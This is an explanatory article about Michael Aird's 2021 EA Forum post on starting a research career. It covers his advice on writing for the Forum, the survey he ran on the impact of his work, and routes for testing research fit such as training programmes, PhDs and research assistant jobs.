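# Michael Aird's Lessons and Advice from Early Longtermist Research

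## What is Michael Aird's 2021 post, and what experience lay behind it?

Michael Aird is a former schoolteacher who became a researcher in the effective altruism movement in early 2020 and later moved into research management and grantmaking. On 27 March 2021, a little over a year into his research career, he published *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. The post is an annotated list of links and short pieces of advice for people who wonder whether research would suit them.

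Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them, including Aird, are drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Some hold a stronger version. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* describes longtermism as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good are to influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. Aird argues for neither version in the post, and writes that he is happy for many people in EA to work on other causes.

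Aird compiled the list after speaking with more than 30 people, mostly at EA conferences, who wanted to know how to start in research, write for the Forum or catch up on the movement's ideas. He kept sending them the same links, so he gathered these in a Google Doc, which he made public after many people told him it had helped. He joked that they might all have been "vicious liars and sycophants". He warned that the list would be most useful to readers interested in research, jobs at explicitly EA organisations or longtermism, because those were the areas he knew.

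### What the post contains

The first of the post's five parts is about writing. Aird links to two talks in which Aaron Gertler encourages people to post on the Forum, and to an offer of feedback on drafts. He suggests things a beginner could write, such as book reviews or a close reading of an influential paper or blog post to find its mistakes. The second idea came from his colleague Linchuan Zhang. Aird also recommends LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI.

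The next part is short and covers research ideas. Its main entry is a collection of questions, sorted by academic discipline, from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Aird also included his own list of history topics worth investigating, which he later marked as less noteworthy than the rest. When a commenter proposed adding the Center for Reducing Suffering's open questions, he declined because they were already in a much larger directory he maintained, and he wanted only collections that would help a newcomer choose. He conceded that his own writing had "perhaps undue prominence" because the post had begun as private notes.

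The third and longest part covers testing fit, which means trying a kind of work to find out whether one is good at it and likes it. Aird lists research training programmes, which are fellowships and internships where beginners do research under a mentor for a limited time. He ordered them alphabetically to avoid picking favourites, and said which two he knew too little about to endorse. He also lists other routes, including a graduate degree, ideally under an excellent supervisor who works on important topics or lets the student do so, and a job as research assistant to someone doing great work. He provides links on volunteering and grants as well. Several of these routes also build career capital, the skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials that help people do valuable work later.

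A fourth part covers how to get "up to speed". In it, Aird recommends *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, and suggests using the Forum's topic pages to find good posts and authors worth contacting. In the last part, on careers in general, he points to a planning template from 80,000 Hours and says that people usually apply for too few positions.

The post contains little autobiography. Aird does not describe his work at Rethink Priorities or the Future of Humanity Institute, which both employed him around that time. In a disclaimer, he says only that he mentions some of his past and present employers and speaks for himself. He discusses his own experience of posting and independent research in a comment under the post, where he moved it because he guessed that it would help fewer people than the links. He wrote most of the comment around August 2020, so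 it reflects about his first eight months in research.

Aird has edited the post since March 2021, adding programmes that commenters named and moving one of his own documents out. The list now includes a series on improving the supply of researchers, which he began in May 2021, and a set of readings on efficient research from that November. In a notice at the top, he directs readers first to a newer post, *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?* (2022), which he considers the better starting point. By then he had given career advice to more than 200 people. He describes the 2021 list as more thorough but less prioritised and less up to date. He thought it might still be worth reading second, but told readers there was now no reason to open another of his older lists, *Some resources I think might be useful to the kinds of people who apply for research roles at Rethink Priorities*.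 The copy he put on LessWrong a day after the original post, titled *Notes on effective-altruism-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the EA Forum*, lacks the notice.

### From teaching to research

Aird taught high school before he became a researcher. He had studied psychology and published one paper in the field, then started teaching in 2018 through Teach For Australia, a programme that combines a teaching job with a master's degree.

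The fullest account of what happened next is Aird's long answer, from September 2020, in Gertler's question thread *How have you become more (or less) engaged with EA* (2020). Aird had heard of effective altruism around September 2018 and begun studying it in earnest a month later. He gave two possible dates for when he had caught up. The first was August 2019, about 10 months after he began studying, by which time he was running an EA club at his school and presenting at local events. At a conference in Australia the next month, he was surprised to find that he knew the ideas better than most people there. The second was around the end of December 2019, after about 14 months, when he published his first proper Forum post and received his first offer of a research job. In between, he had applied for about 30 positions.

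The job was at Convergence Analysis, a small group working on strategy for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In 2020 he did a summer research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the future. Later that year he joined Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tries to help funders and charities make better decisions. Rethink Priorities (2020) named him as one of five researchers hired that year, as it restarted its longtermist work. It had 16 staff at the time. Davis's *Ask Rethink Priorities Anything (AMA)* (2020), a public question session in mid-December, lists him as an Associate Researcher, when he had been there for about a month.

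The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a multidisciplinary research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, according to the *FHI Final Report*. Aird was a Research Scholar there. His published biographies do not give dates for this job, but in May 2021 he referred to "either of my current jobs", and FHI was most likely the second. If so, he was fairly new to both employers when he published the list, which may help to explain why he wrote so little about them in it.

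### How long it took to catch up

A reader of Gertler's thread asked Aird how long all this studying had taken, to get a rough sense of how feasible it would be for others. Aird's first answer left out audio and video. He revised it within a day and was startled by the new total, writing "What!? That sounds like a lot!"

| Kind of study | Hours a week | Over 52 weeks | When he did it |
|---|---|---|---|
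| Video | about 4 | about 210 | while eating or on an exercise bike |
| Audiobooks and podcasts | 10–15 | 520–780 | while commuting, doing housework or donating plasma |
| Everything else | 5–15 | 260–780 | evenings, weekends and school holidays |
| Total | 19–34 | about 990–1,770 | |

Aird's own estimate was roughly 1,400 hours, which matches the midpoints of the ranges. Those midpoints of 4, 12.5 and 10 hours add up to 26.5 hours a week, or 1,378 a year. Without video and audio, the total is 10 hours a week, or 520 a year. Aird attached "maybe" to nearly every number, called the 5 to 15 hours a guess made "pretty unconfidently", and was working from memory, a year or more after much of it. The total would be around 800 hours if the period lasted 10 months at the lowest weekly figure, and more than 2,000 if it lasted 14 months at the highest.

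For the time Aird had to set aside, 520 hours is the better guide, because the rest was listening that replaced history lectures, Netflix and the like. But the listening was still study, and by his count it made up almost half of the total. A newcomer who has no commute, or who can't absorb a serious book while washing up, would have to find those hours elsewhere. Aird was also unusually motivated. He was teaching four-fifths of full time and finishing the master's degree, yet he found the reading so interesting that he used it to reward himself for getting through his other work.

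Aird wrote that he had at first treated effective altruism as a sprint, spending too little time with his partner and talking to her about it too constantly. By September 2020 he was treating it as a marathon. He had married that year, his career change had worked, and his research job let him read and argue about ideas during working hours, whereas as a teacher he had to do so in the evening.

### What he studied, and what he would change

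He began with 80,000 Hours' career guide and articles, and listened to every episode of its podcast. He watched nearly all the recorded talks from the movement's main conferences since 2016. He bookmarked and worked through any Forum or LessWrong posts that looked relevant, and separately went down the list of the most upvoted posts. He spent much of his listening time on *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a very long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he finished it only around February 2020, after he had the job, and doubted that its later parts had made much difference. He also learned what the work involved from the sample tasks employers set when he applied for jobs.

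Aird looked to the recommendations of three well-known people in the movement when choosing books, and favoured titles that more than one of them had named. By September 2020 he had finished between 30 and 38, depending on what one counts as a book. In *A ranked list of all EA-relevant (audio)books I've read* (2021), he wrote that he might never have read a non-fiction book before he discovered effective altruism. He ranked *The Precipice* first and *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on prediction, second. He told readers not to rely on the order because he had forgotten much of what he read, could not say which books had led to which good results, and had found some useful only for a particular project. One reader, Hauke Hillebrandt, objected that too many of the books were by men and that the list would only reinforce a canon the movement already shared. Aird agreed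 that shared sources could limit people's thinking, but replied that many of the books had become standard for good reason and that plenty of newcomers had not heard of them.

If he were starting again, Aird would replace the old career guide with a shorter summary that 80,000 Hours had since published, and he would read *The Precipice* before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence* may have influenced him more, but he thought this was only because he read it so early. The larger change would be to work mainly from the Forum. When Aird started, the good material was scattered across many sites. By September 2020 the Forum had topic tags and far more summaries and collections, some of which he had written so that others could catch up faster than he had. A newcomer who followed this advice might need far fewer than 1,400 hours, though Aird gave no estimate.

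He also came to recommend Anki, a flashcard program that shows each card again at growing intervals to help the user remember it. Aird didn't start making cards as he read until 2021, after an article persuaded him to use the program properly. He soon saw that he could post the finished cards on the Forum as a summary of the book with almost no extra effort, and he began to add notes on how the book had changed his mind. Because he had not done this earlier, most of the books in his ranking have no summary and no explanation of why he placed them where he did. After only a few weeks of use, he guessed that many people in the movement would gain from making cards, and by 2022 he was suggesting that readers "at least" consider it.

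### His experience in 2021, and the jobs that followed

On 19 May 2021, less than two months after the post, Aird wrote that he had done the full-time equivalent of about six months of academic research, which produced the one paper, and about one year of longtermist research at EA organisations. This note appeared in *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), a running thread of short notes that he kept under his Forum username. It introduced a set of readings on how to do high-impact research, and he said there that he had no "excellent, one-size-fits-all, easy-win answers", only scraps and ideas. He was in a good position to describe how an outsider gets a first research job because he had just done it, but he had no experience of his own to draw on about what makes a research career go well over ten years.

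Aird soon rose to Senior Research Manager at Rethink Priorities, where, according to his later Forum profile, he mostly co-led the team on AI governance and strategy and did some research on nuclear risk. He was also a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects supporting the movement. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to the IAPS page *Michael Aird*, he was its co-director until November 2023, then an adviser, while holding a fellowship at the research organisation RAND. He became an associate director of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, having joined its predecessor in its first months and helped it grow to more than 100 people.

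Aird is now AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy, where he leads grantmaking on AI, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird*. MATS's *Michael Aird* lists him as a board member of MATS, an AI safety research training programme of the kind his 2021 post urged beginners to try.

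## Should a beginning researcher publish on the EA Forum?

Aird usually said yes. In May 2021, he wrote that "Maybe you should start posting?" was one of the things he said most often when giving career advice. He added that the right choice depends on the person. His own record supports some of his reasons better than others.

### What a beginner could write

Most of the writing that Aird proposes in *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* takes patience more than original ideas. Besides book reviews and Zhang's error checks, beginners can write summaries, which condense a book or a body of research for people who won't read it, and collections, which put scattered material in one place. They can also try to answer a question from the lists Aird links to. Error checking is probably the most demanding of these tasks, because Zhang had in mind both factual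 and conceptual mistakes, especially in work by people the movement respects.

For readers who still have no topic, Gertler wrote a list of prompts, *Why you (yes, you) should write for the EA Forum*, to go with one of his talks. He asks what the reader knows more about than almost anyone, what most people in the movement get wrong, and where the reader last donated and why. Someone who has hired staff could write advice for people applying for the same kind of job.

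Some people worry that their idea misses an obvious insight or repeats something they haven't come across. Aird thought this mattered mainly because the writer might have learned more quickly by reading than by slowly crafting a post. Someone who can write a rough version quickly could therefore do so. Anyone else could ask around first, or post a short question on the Forum, outlining the idea and asking what to read. This reasoning covers only the writer's time, but a redundant post also takes up readers' time, a problem Aird discussed two months later.

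### Six reasons on each side

On 23 May 2021 Aird published *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*. He listed six reasons on each side, roughly ordered by how much weight he thought they should carry in a typical case.

| Order | Posting could help the writer to | Posting could also |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | test their fit for research or writing | take time and energy from other things |
| 2 | improve their knowledge, opinions and skills | leave readers no wiser, or mislead them |
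| 3 | help other people improve the world | spread information that causes harm |
| 4 | show employers and funders what they can do | harm the writer's reputation or network |
| 5 | build a network | lead to unpleasant experiences |
| 6 | gain enjoyment and satisfaction | be something the writer dreads |

The top two reasons for posting concern the writer's own development, so a post could be worth writing even if few people read it. Aird used "better opinions" to mean considered views on questions that nobody can yet settle. For example, writing a post about whether it is better to donate and work now or later gave him tentative views that guided some of his donations and career decisions.

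He also thought some people overestimate how hard it is to be useful to readers. The movement was small, new and on average young, so many simple jobs remained undone. Nobody had summarised certain fields for it or built some of the databases that "obviously" ought to exist. Aird said anyone could have made a couple of his more useful posts. This argument weakens as other people fill the gaps.

### What his own posting showed

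Aird had a lot of experience posting on the EA Forum, and thought he might have published more original posts there in 2020 than anyone else.

He learned less from comments on those posts than he might have guessed, but he learned a lot from writing them and from a survey he ran about his work. In hindsight, he thought he should have more often asked people who knew more about his topics to review his early drafts. If his experience is typical, beginners will do much of their learning before they publish, and should put more effort into finding one good reviewer than into attracting comments.

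The evidence about jobs is harder to interpret. In theory, a good post could let an applicant skip a work test, a sample task employers set for applicants. This had happened to Aird only once in about 20 applications to EA organisations, although he had often submitted posts as writing samples.

Aird still thought that posting might have improved or sped up his career. Several times, readers of his posts were involved in selection processes where the employer invited him to apply, or he came close to an offer or received one. But he thought those people might have heard about his work anyway. He would also have entered the public hiring rounds without an invitation, and he believed that employers had relied more on his work tests than on his posts.

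The best evidence that posting helped Aird is that some of the invitations let him enter hiring rounds closed to the public. Beginners can't count on many closed rounds, and Aird himself found it plausible that employers should usually or always hold open ones. He was also offered his first research job at about the same time as he published his first proper post, so his posts can hardly have won him that job. He wrote some of the later posts for his employer, Convergence Analysis. His story is therefore better evidence that posting helps someone who already works in research than that it helps an outsider get in.

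He was more confident that posting had helped him build his network, saying it "definitely" had. People began asking him for career advice and for comments on their drafts and plans. He expected the career benefits to come mostly from organisations close to the movement, and mostly in research. For other employers, he thought a university assignment would often be as useful as a Forum post, or more so.

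Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, gave an employer's view in a July 2021 comment under the March post. He considered reading and writing independent research for the Forum, and getting feedback on it, one of the best things applicants to organisations like his could do. He said this improves their odds of being successful researchers, which is not the same as being hired, and he gave no figures. He also recommended becoming a top forecaster on a site such as Metaculus, which scores users on the accuracy of their predictions. He thought people underrated this as a credential.

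### Time, dangerous information and reputation

Aird thought the most common good reason not to write a post was opportunity cost, the value of what a person could otherwise have done with the same time and energy. It is high for academics, who get little or no credit towards promotion for writing on the Forum. It is much lower for people who share something they have already written, such as a university essay or a blog post, and Aird wanted more people to do this. He even found it plausible that everyone in the movement should at some point adapt one essay or write one short note.

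A post can waste readers' time by being obvious, irrelevant or unclear, and it can mislead them if it is wrong. Aird thought that people more often worry about this too much than too little. Writers can get feedback before posting, open with a clear summary and say how confident they are. The site also offers some protection, since posts with few votes soon drop off the front page, commenters point out flaws, and tags and search help readers find better material.

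These protections do little against information hazards, Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Even drawing attention to an idea that is already public can be dangerous. Aird had held back several pieces of writing for this reason, and felt a few things on the Forum perhaps should not have appeared there. But he also thought people sometimes overestimate the danger in a particular case.

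He gave no rule for deciding, but advised worried writers to read about the subject and about the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that when several people could each release the same information, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to release it, even if the others hold back. Beginners are badly placed to make this judgement alone, which is another reason to show a draft privately to someone who knows the field.

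In his March post, Aird encouraged people to write a rough version if they could do it quickly. But in his May post, he wrote that anyone who wants a job at an EA organisation and tends to "fire off many quickly written posts" should give at least a little thought to the risk to their reputation. He included himself in this group and had some signs that posting had slightly hurt his own reputation, though he thought it more likely that posting had helped his career overall. He also guessed that a person's posts would rarely cause an employer to reject them, and that when they did, the employer would often be making a mistake, for example by judging an applicant on a hasty post from a year before. Using a pseudonym removes most of the risk, but the author then gets no credit for good work.

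### Why people hold back

Aird lists fear last among the reasons against posting, though he thought it was one of the most common and powerful in practice. He sympathised, but believed fear was holding people back unnecessarily.

People who hesitate to post often say that the Forum's standard looks too high, or that they expect harsh criticism or no response at all. Busy specialists lack the time. Some people with technical backgrounds have had little practice writing long prose, and writing is harder in a second language. Committed members of the movement can find that someone has already said what they wanted to say. Others know a field well but have never thought of writing about it.

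General encouragement to publish does not suit everyone. Some confident writers would post too many half-finished thoughts if they felt no intimidation, while more careful people need encouragement. Aird suggested that readers consider which reasons they tend to overweight and talk it over with "someone who doesn't live in your brain".

### Does the Forum reward good work?

Two weeks after the May post appeared, a commenter called cole_haus suggested that the Forum might give writers the wrong incentives, a problem Aird had not listed. Aird, posting as MichaelA, asked whether this meant spending too much time on posts or bending one's beliefs to please readers. He considered wasted time the bigger problem, though not a huge one. He also pointed out that everyone already responds to some incentives, and that the Forum's might be better than those a writer would otherwise face.

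cole_haus replied that votes and comments could also shift what people pay attention to. The Forum seemed to this commenter to favour confidence and simplicity over nuance, to reward certain kinds of criticism and "drama", and to discourage highly technical or unfamiliar work. cole_haus called this a vague impression and said that such faults would be hard to avoid on any site of this kind. If the impression is right, it weakens one of Aird's safeguards, because votes would then push down some good posts along with the bad ones. A beginner who writes a careful technical post and gets few votes should not conclude much about their ability.

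Aird admitted that the attention had affected him and that he had at times been mildly or moderately "addicted" to the Forum. He said this had sometimes been somewhat bad for him but was mostly neutral or slightly good, and that he had managed it more deliberately since mid-2020. It had also replaced similar habits, he said, including video games and stand-up comedy.

*When you should not write on the EA Forum* (meugen, 2025) objects more broadly that ideas need a period of independent thought before a small community discusses them. Feedback that comes too early can reinforce a writer's biases or send the work in the wrong direction, especially in a movement that meugen calls a bubble. Writers may also know people who are smarter than the average Forum reader and would tell them more in private. A LinkedIn post might be better for making contacts.

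The point about private conversations is consistent with Aird's experience that comments on published posts taught him less than he expected. But it depends on the writer already knowing people to talk to, and many beginners hope to meet them by posting. The case for thinking alone applies mainly to original ideas and is a much weaker reason not to post a book summary.

The user MichaelDickens replied to meugen that opportunity cost was the biggest reason not to write, as Aird had also said. meugen agreed that posting was worthwhile for people who can express their thoughts clearly and quickly, but doubted that the Forum teaches this skill well. Another user, Davidmanheim, thought that discussions in the comments were probably a better way to get feedback and practise parts of the skill. A nervous beginner could therefore start by commenting, which takes less effort than writing a full post.

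### Showing readers what a claim rests on

Reasoning transparency means writing so that readers can see what a claim rests on and how confident the author is. Aird mentions it as a way to avoid misleading people and as a skill that posting might improve. The standard guide is by Muehlhauser (2017), who wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He recommends opening with a summary that links to the details, saying which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and stating how confident one is in each major claim and why.

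One of his examples concerns movement sensors that people wear to track their sleep. Muehlhauser wrote that "supposedly (I haven't checked)" these sensors correlate well with laboratory recordings on at least two key variables, and he quoted the reviews he had relied on in a footnote. An ordinary author might have written only that the sensors agree well with the recordings. With just a few more words, Muehlhauser told readers that he had not looked at the original studies and limited the claim to particular measurements.

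This makes it easier for a beginner to publish honestly, because a writer can admit to having only skimmed a paper or to relying on a vague impression from conversations. It can also improve the work. *Reasoning Transparency*, by Effective Thesis, an organisation that advises students on research, says that writers who try to lay out their reasoning may notice problems they would otherwise have missed, though academia does not always reward the effort.

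The practice can take a lot of work. Muehlhauser describes a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell with 125 endnotes, and says that most analysts should not go that far. Aird returned to the subject in a 2022 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. According to Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*, he also discussed simple ways to improve writing about research, and the uses of quantitative thinking and "reductionism", which broadly means breaking a question into parts.

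A mathematician argued in the comments on the Forum's copy of Muehlhauser's guide that that analytical style works badly for some ideas, such as a comprehensive worldview, because taking them apart can hide how their pieces connect. A commenter called bruce replied that even someone judging a claim about capitalism would want to know whether it came from Nobel prize-winning research, a survey of 100 people or personal experience.

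## How useful was Aird's early research, and how could he tell?

After about eight months as a longtermist researcher, Aird had published a great deal. In *Please take a survey on the quality/impact of things I’ve written* (2020), he wrote that he was "a tad in the dark" about how good this work was and asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong to answer an anonymous survey. He wanted to inform his career plans and find out whether other researchers should do the same.

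### Why feedback was hard to get

Aird said it was harder to tell how well his research was going than it had been when he was a teacher, though he did not claim that the research itself was harder. A teacher can see whether students' test scores go up, and an academic can at least count published papers. But Aird was trying to improve the world compared with what would have happened without his work, and nobody can observe that alternative. The problem is worse for abstract research, which seldom leads straight to a decision whose results anyone can check, and for longtermist work, because most of its intended benefits lie far in the future.

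He therefore looked for earlier signs of success. He wanted to know whether people read his work, thought it well reasoned and important, and changed their beliefs or plans because of it. He already had some evidence, but much of it came from people who had contacted him under their own names. People who admire an author's work are more likely to write to him, and few want to criticize him harshly when he knows who they are. An anonymous survey would make criticism easier, and a public request might reach readers who wouldn't have written to him unprompted.

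Aird thought the most useful answers would come from experts and from people with important decisions to make, but because the survey was anonymous, he usually could not tell who they were. Only six of the first 21 respondents gave a name. Rethink Priorities had a related problem with the survey that partly inspired Aird's. It had asked decision-makers and donors whether its research had influenced them, and received 47 responses. It warned readers not to take the precise results too seriously, partly because some of those people mattered far more than others.

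### What the first 21 respondents wrote

The Forum's moderators were unsure whether the survey was relevant enough for the front page. They promoted it briefly and then removed it, which probably reduced the number of responses. By 8 September 2020, 22 people had responded. Aird, posting as MichaelA, summarised the first 21 responses that day.

| Subject of the written answers | People who answered, out of 21 | What they reported |
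|---|---|---|
| Effects on beliefs | 9 | mostly small shifts |
| Effects on decisions or plans | 5 | one substantial contribution to a respondent's own work, and several smaller or possible effects |
| What put them off | 15 | lack of time, irrelevant topics, long or rambling posts, missing summaries, material they already knew |
| General feedback | 10 | encouragement, requests for shorter posts, praise for summaries and collections, some criticism of the original research |

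The largest effect any respondent reported on their plans was on a piece of work that Aird considered quite valuable. Another respondent said his list of history topics had influenced them somewhat. A third thought that a post on improving the future by influencing people's benevolence, intelligence and power might inform an important decision. One respondent said their beliefs had been affected by comments that Aird made on someone else's draft and never published as research.

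Reports of changed beliefs are weak evidence even when people answer honestly. *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) examined questions such as whether information makes someone more or less supportive of a policy. It found that they measure change poorly, largely because people answer a different question from the one asked. A reader who simply agreed with one of Aird's posts might therefore report that it had changed their mind. The nine answers may overstate his influence, although most respondents reported little.

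Aird also warned that the sample was tiny, that the respondents had chosen to take part, and that they may have wanted to spare his feelings. Self-selection and politeness would both tend to produce praise, so the criticism deserves more weight than the compliments. Complaints about length and missing summaries also came up in answers to two questions, though the same people may have made them twice.

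### What Aird concluded

The clearest lesson was about presentation. Aird decided to include summaries more consistently and to make each post's point clear early. He had already intended to do this and had predicted that respondents would ask for it, but their answers motivated him further. He also resolved to consider being more concise, even if this meant publishing less or leaving things out, though he was "not totally sold" on giving up precision or completeness. He admitted that his long write-up of the survey was a poor start to being concise.

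One respondent thought Aird was too concerned with defining terms exactly. Aird did not believe that words have only one correct use, but he took the remark as a sign that he sometimes gave that impression.

He also concluded that he should feel less pressure to write quickly. He didn't expect this to slow him down, because pressure had not been the main reason he had written so much. But if he slowed down for some other reason, he would feel less bad about it.

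The survey didn't change his overall opinion of his work, but it made him slightly more sure of that opinion and slightly more confident about staying in research for now. He had wanted to be a researcher or writer before he heard of effective altruism, and the responses made him a little less worried that this wish was distorting his judgement.

That is a lot to draw from 21 readers. They could say whether they found his posts useful, but not whether he would have done more good in operations or the civil service, the alternatives he mentions. But Aird treated the survey as only one input among many, and his confidence changed only slightly.

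### Why readers preferred the summaries and collections

Respondents found Aird's summaries and collections very useful, but some were unimpressed by his original research. He had expected a difference in this direction, but its size surprised him. This made him more confident that the collections in particular had been worth making.

A commenter called HowieL, apparently Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours, offered an explanation based on audience size rather than quality. Most original research is meant for far fewer people than a summary is, so fewer people will find it useful in a survey of general readers. He had not read enough of Aird's original work to know whether this applied to it, but he thought the summaries and collections were useful and that too few people made them.

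Aird thought this was a good point but doubted that it explained everything. In his view, readers outside the intended audience would more naturally say nothing, or say the topic was irrelevant to them, than call the work not useful. He allowed that some might not realise they were outside the audience, and that others might consider their own subject so important that anything useless to them seemed useless in general.

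Lempel's explanation about audience size can account for why few people used a piece of research. It accounts less well for some respondents' view that the original work wasn't very impressive, which is a judgement of its quality. With so few respondents, though, that might be the opinion of only two or three people.

Employers and grantmakers seemed to have the opposite preference from readers, which puzzled Aird. His original research and ideas, or the promise they saw in him, appeared to have helped him in several selection processes. He had no sign that his summaries or collections had helped, though they might have. This is probably because readers want something they can use now, while an employer hiring a researcher wants evidence that the person can work out something new. A beginner who writes only summaries could therefore be very useful to readers but leave an employer unsure about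 their research ability.

Aird suspected that much of his writing was less useful to people who already knew the movement's ideas well, as one would expect from work meant to make those ideas accessible. Respondents tended to mention his recent posts favourably a little more often than his older ones. He guessed that this was because his work was improving, more people were paying attention to him, and readers remembered recent posts better.

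### Who cited his work, and what they used it for

Aird also cited citations of his posts as evidence, in his comment under *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*. The people citing him included some prominent researchers he respected. Most of the citations were in other Forum posts and comments, but at least two were in potentially important reports published elsewhere. One was by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity. It had also asked him to review the report, and he heard that his comments had improved it.

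The work people cited most often was probably his database of existential risk estimates. Aird (2020) announced it that April in *Database of existential risk estimates*, as a project for Convergence Analysis. The database gathers published estimates of how likely existential catastrophes and similarly extreme outcomes are, and Aird hoped others would help expand it. He also provided a blank spreadsheet for readers' own estimates and discussed the advantages and drawbacks of putting numbers on such risks.

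Aird says people often cited him because he had written a handy summary of an idea they wanted to mention. Such a citation shows that his work saved someone time, but they might have reached the same conclusion without it. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft AI Impacts page that reviews how likely various people think it is that AI will threaten humanity's existence, relied on his work more clearly. The page says that it "draws heavily" from Aird's database, though this does not show that the estimates changed anyone's mind.

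Aird had only a little evidence that his research had influenced people's thinking. One organisation he respected had discussed its theory of change (how its work is supposed to achieve its goals) after reading a related post of his. That is closer to the effect he wanted than dozens of passing citations would be, but he does not name the organisation or say whether it changed anything.

### The directory of research questions

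Aird's *A central directory for open research questions* shows how hard it is to trace a work's influence through to its final effects. It collects other people's lists of questions worth studying, and he kept adding to it until December 2022. Effective Thesis' *Explore research agendas related to the topics we recommend* lists it first among the collections that cover several causes.

Aird heard that the directory had been the basis for a list by 80,000 Hours, or had at least made it much easier to compile. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* says its compilers worked mainly from other people's collections. It also credits at least six entries to two of Aird's other posts, including one about the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to survive. The compilers often chose a question because it illustrated a field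 well, even when another seemed more important, so inclusion is only a mild endorsement.

In a later review of the directory, Aird wrote that people had used it less than he would have guessed. He did not know for certain of anyone who had chosen a project from it and finished the work, though someone may have done so without telling him. The directory had substantially influenced the 80,000 Hours list and another by a researcher called Lizka, but he had seen no clear signs of impact from those lists either. He called this "kinda surprising and sad". One reader said they occasionally returned to the directory when deciding what to research, and thought it might have led to many good outcomes.

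Another commenter had tried to interest people in EA Israel in a similar list, with very little success even in one-to-one conversations. The commenter thought that even small contributions to research can be intimidating and slow, and that people struggle to work alone on somebody else's question. Recognition, a chance to build career capital and working with a partner might help. Aird eventually gave up a plan for a central, editable database of research projects and turned to other ways of helping new researchers, such as making good mentoring more widely available.

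### Should other researchers survey their readers?

Aird's first answer was that most or all EA research organisations should run such surveys, and that individuals might experiment with them. He spent about an hour and ten minutes writing and promoting his own and two hours studying the responses, plus about five hours on the public write-up, which others could skip. He said he had benefited "noticeably, but not incredibly much".

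He also recommended writing down predictions before reading the responses, as he had done. Some of his results were notably better or worse than he had predicted, and without the predictions he might not have known how surprised to be. Next time, he would ask for permission to quote people's comments.

A commenter pointed out that Aird had not counted the respondents' time, and that people would tire of surveys if every researcher ran one. Aird agreed and narrowed his advice. He still thought most EA research organisations should probably run a survey at least once, but often a shorter one sent to a chosen group. He thought relatively few individuals should advertise one publicly, mainly those who, like him, had written a lot on many subjects for a broad audience. Someone who writes a few papers on a narrow topic could instead ask the people who work on it. Lempel suggested closing a survey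 after a small number of responses. The earliest respondents might not be typical, but they could show how the keenest readers use the work.

Asking experts does not guarantee a reliable answer. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers to judge how many times more valuable one piece of work was than another. The 15 works ranged from a Forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers put them in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about the size of the differences. One researcher's comparisons implied that the most valuable work was worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another's implied a ratio of about 4 trillion.

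Their individual judgements were inconsistent as well. One researcher's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the figure at 33 when he compared the two directly. Each researcher had spent only an hour or two on the task, and Sempere expected that they would have made better estimates with more time. A commenter suggested having the researchers discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the works again.

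## How should someone find out whether research suits them?

By 2022, Aird's usual answer was to apply for many jobs, grants, degrees and internships and see what happened. In March 2021, he had listed training programmes, graduate study, research assistance, grants and independent research without saying which to try first. These options differ a good deal in how long they take and how much useful feedback a beginner gets.

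### What each route can teach

A training programme has a fixed end, so a person who turns out to dislike research loses little time. A PhD is a much larger commitment. *how to phd*, a guide for people in the movement, says a PhD takes three to seven years and warns that students may lose relationships and knowledge of the movement's work during that time. They also need a strategy for handling academic incentives if they want to do anything besides pursue prestige, such as publish papers of direct practical use. That is a lot to take on just to find out whether one likes research, though a PhD may suit someone who already knows they like it.

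A grant pays for time but may not come with a supervisor. Applying for a grant also takes more judgement at the start than applying for a job, because the applicant has to propose a project rather than take tests designed by an employer. Aird had seen people apply to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, without knowing what kinds of things it funds.

Research assistance seems to have surprised Aird most. In May 2021 he posted notes in MichaelA's quick takes from a call with an assistant to a researcher he considered great. The assistant thought he had definitely learned more than he would have in a PhD. He mostly reviewed literature across the researcher's broad field. The researcher needed these reviews for his own projects, so he had a strong reason to give quick and careful feedback. If the assistant had worked on separate projects, the feedback would have been more like a grade.

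But the assistant had little practice in choosing projects or starting drafts from scratch, and he had no public work with his name on it. Someone could therefore do well as an assistant and still not know whether they would enjoy running their own research.

Aird had now heard from two people who had done such jobs, both very positive about them, and he wondered whether the movement should recommend the role about as often as it recommends PhDs. HStencil, a research assistant in a field close to economics at a major university, replied that these accounts described working for a good supervisor. A bad supervisor can make the job "positively nightmarish", and it is harder than applicants expect to tell in advance which kind they will get. The work also tends to be uneven, with late nights in some weeks and almost nothing to do in others.

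Denise Melchin (2020) writes in *My mistakes on the path to impact* that in 2019 she spent a few hundred hours assisting a researcher on a grant, then stopped because the job did not suit her and did not seem to lead to a secure position. A beginner considering such a job should try to ask the researcher's previous assistants what they did next.

### Why Aird told people to apply

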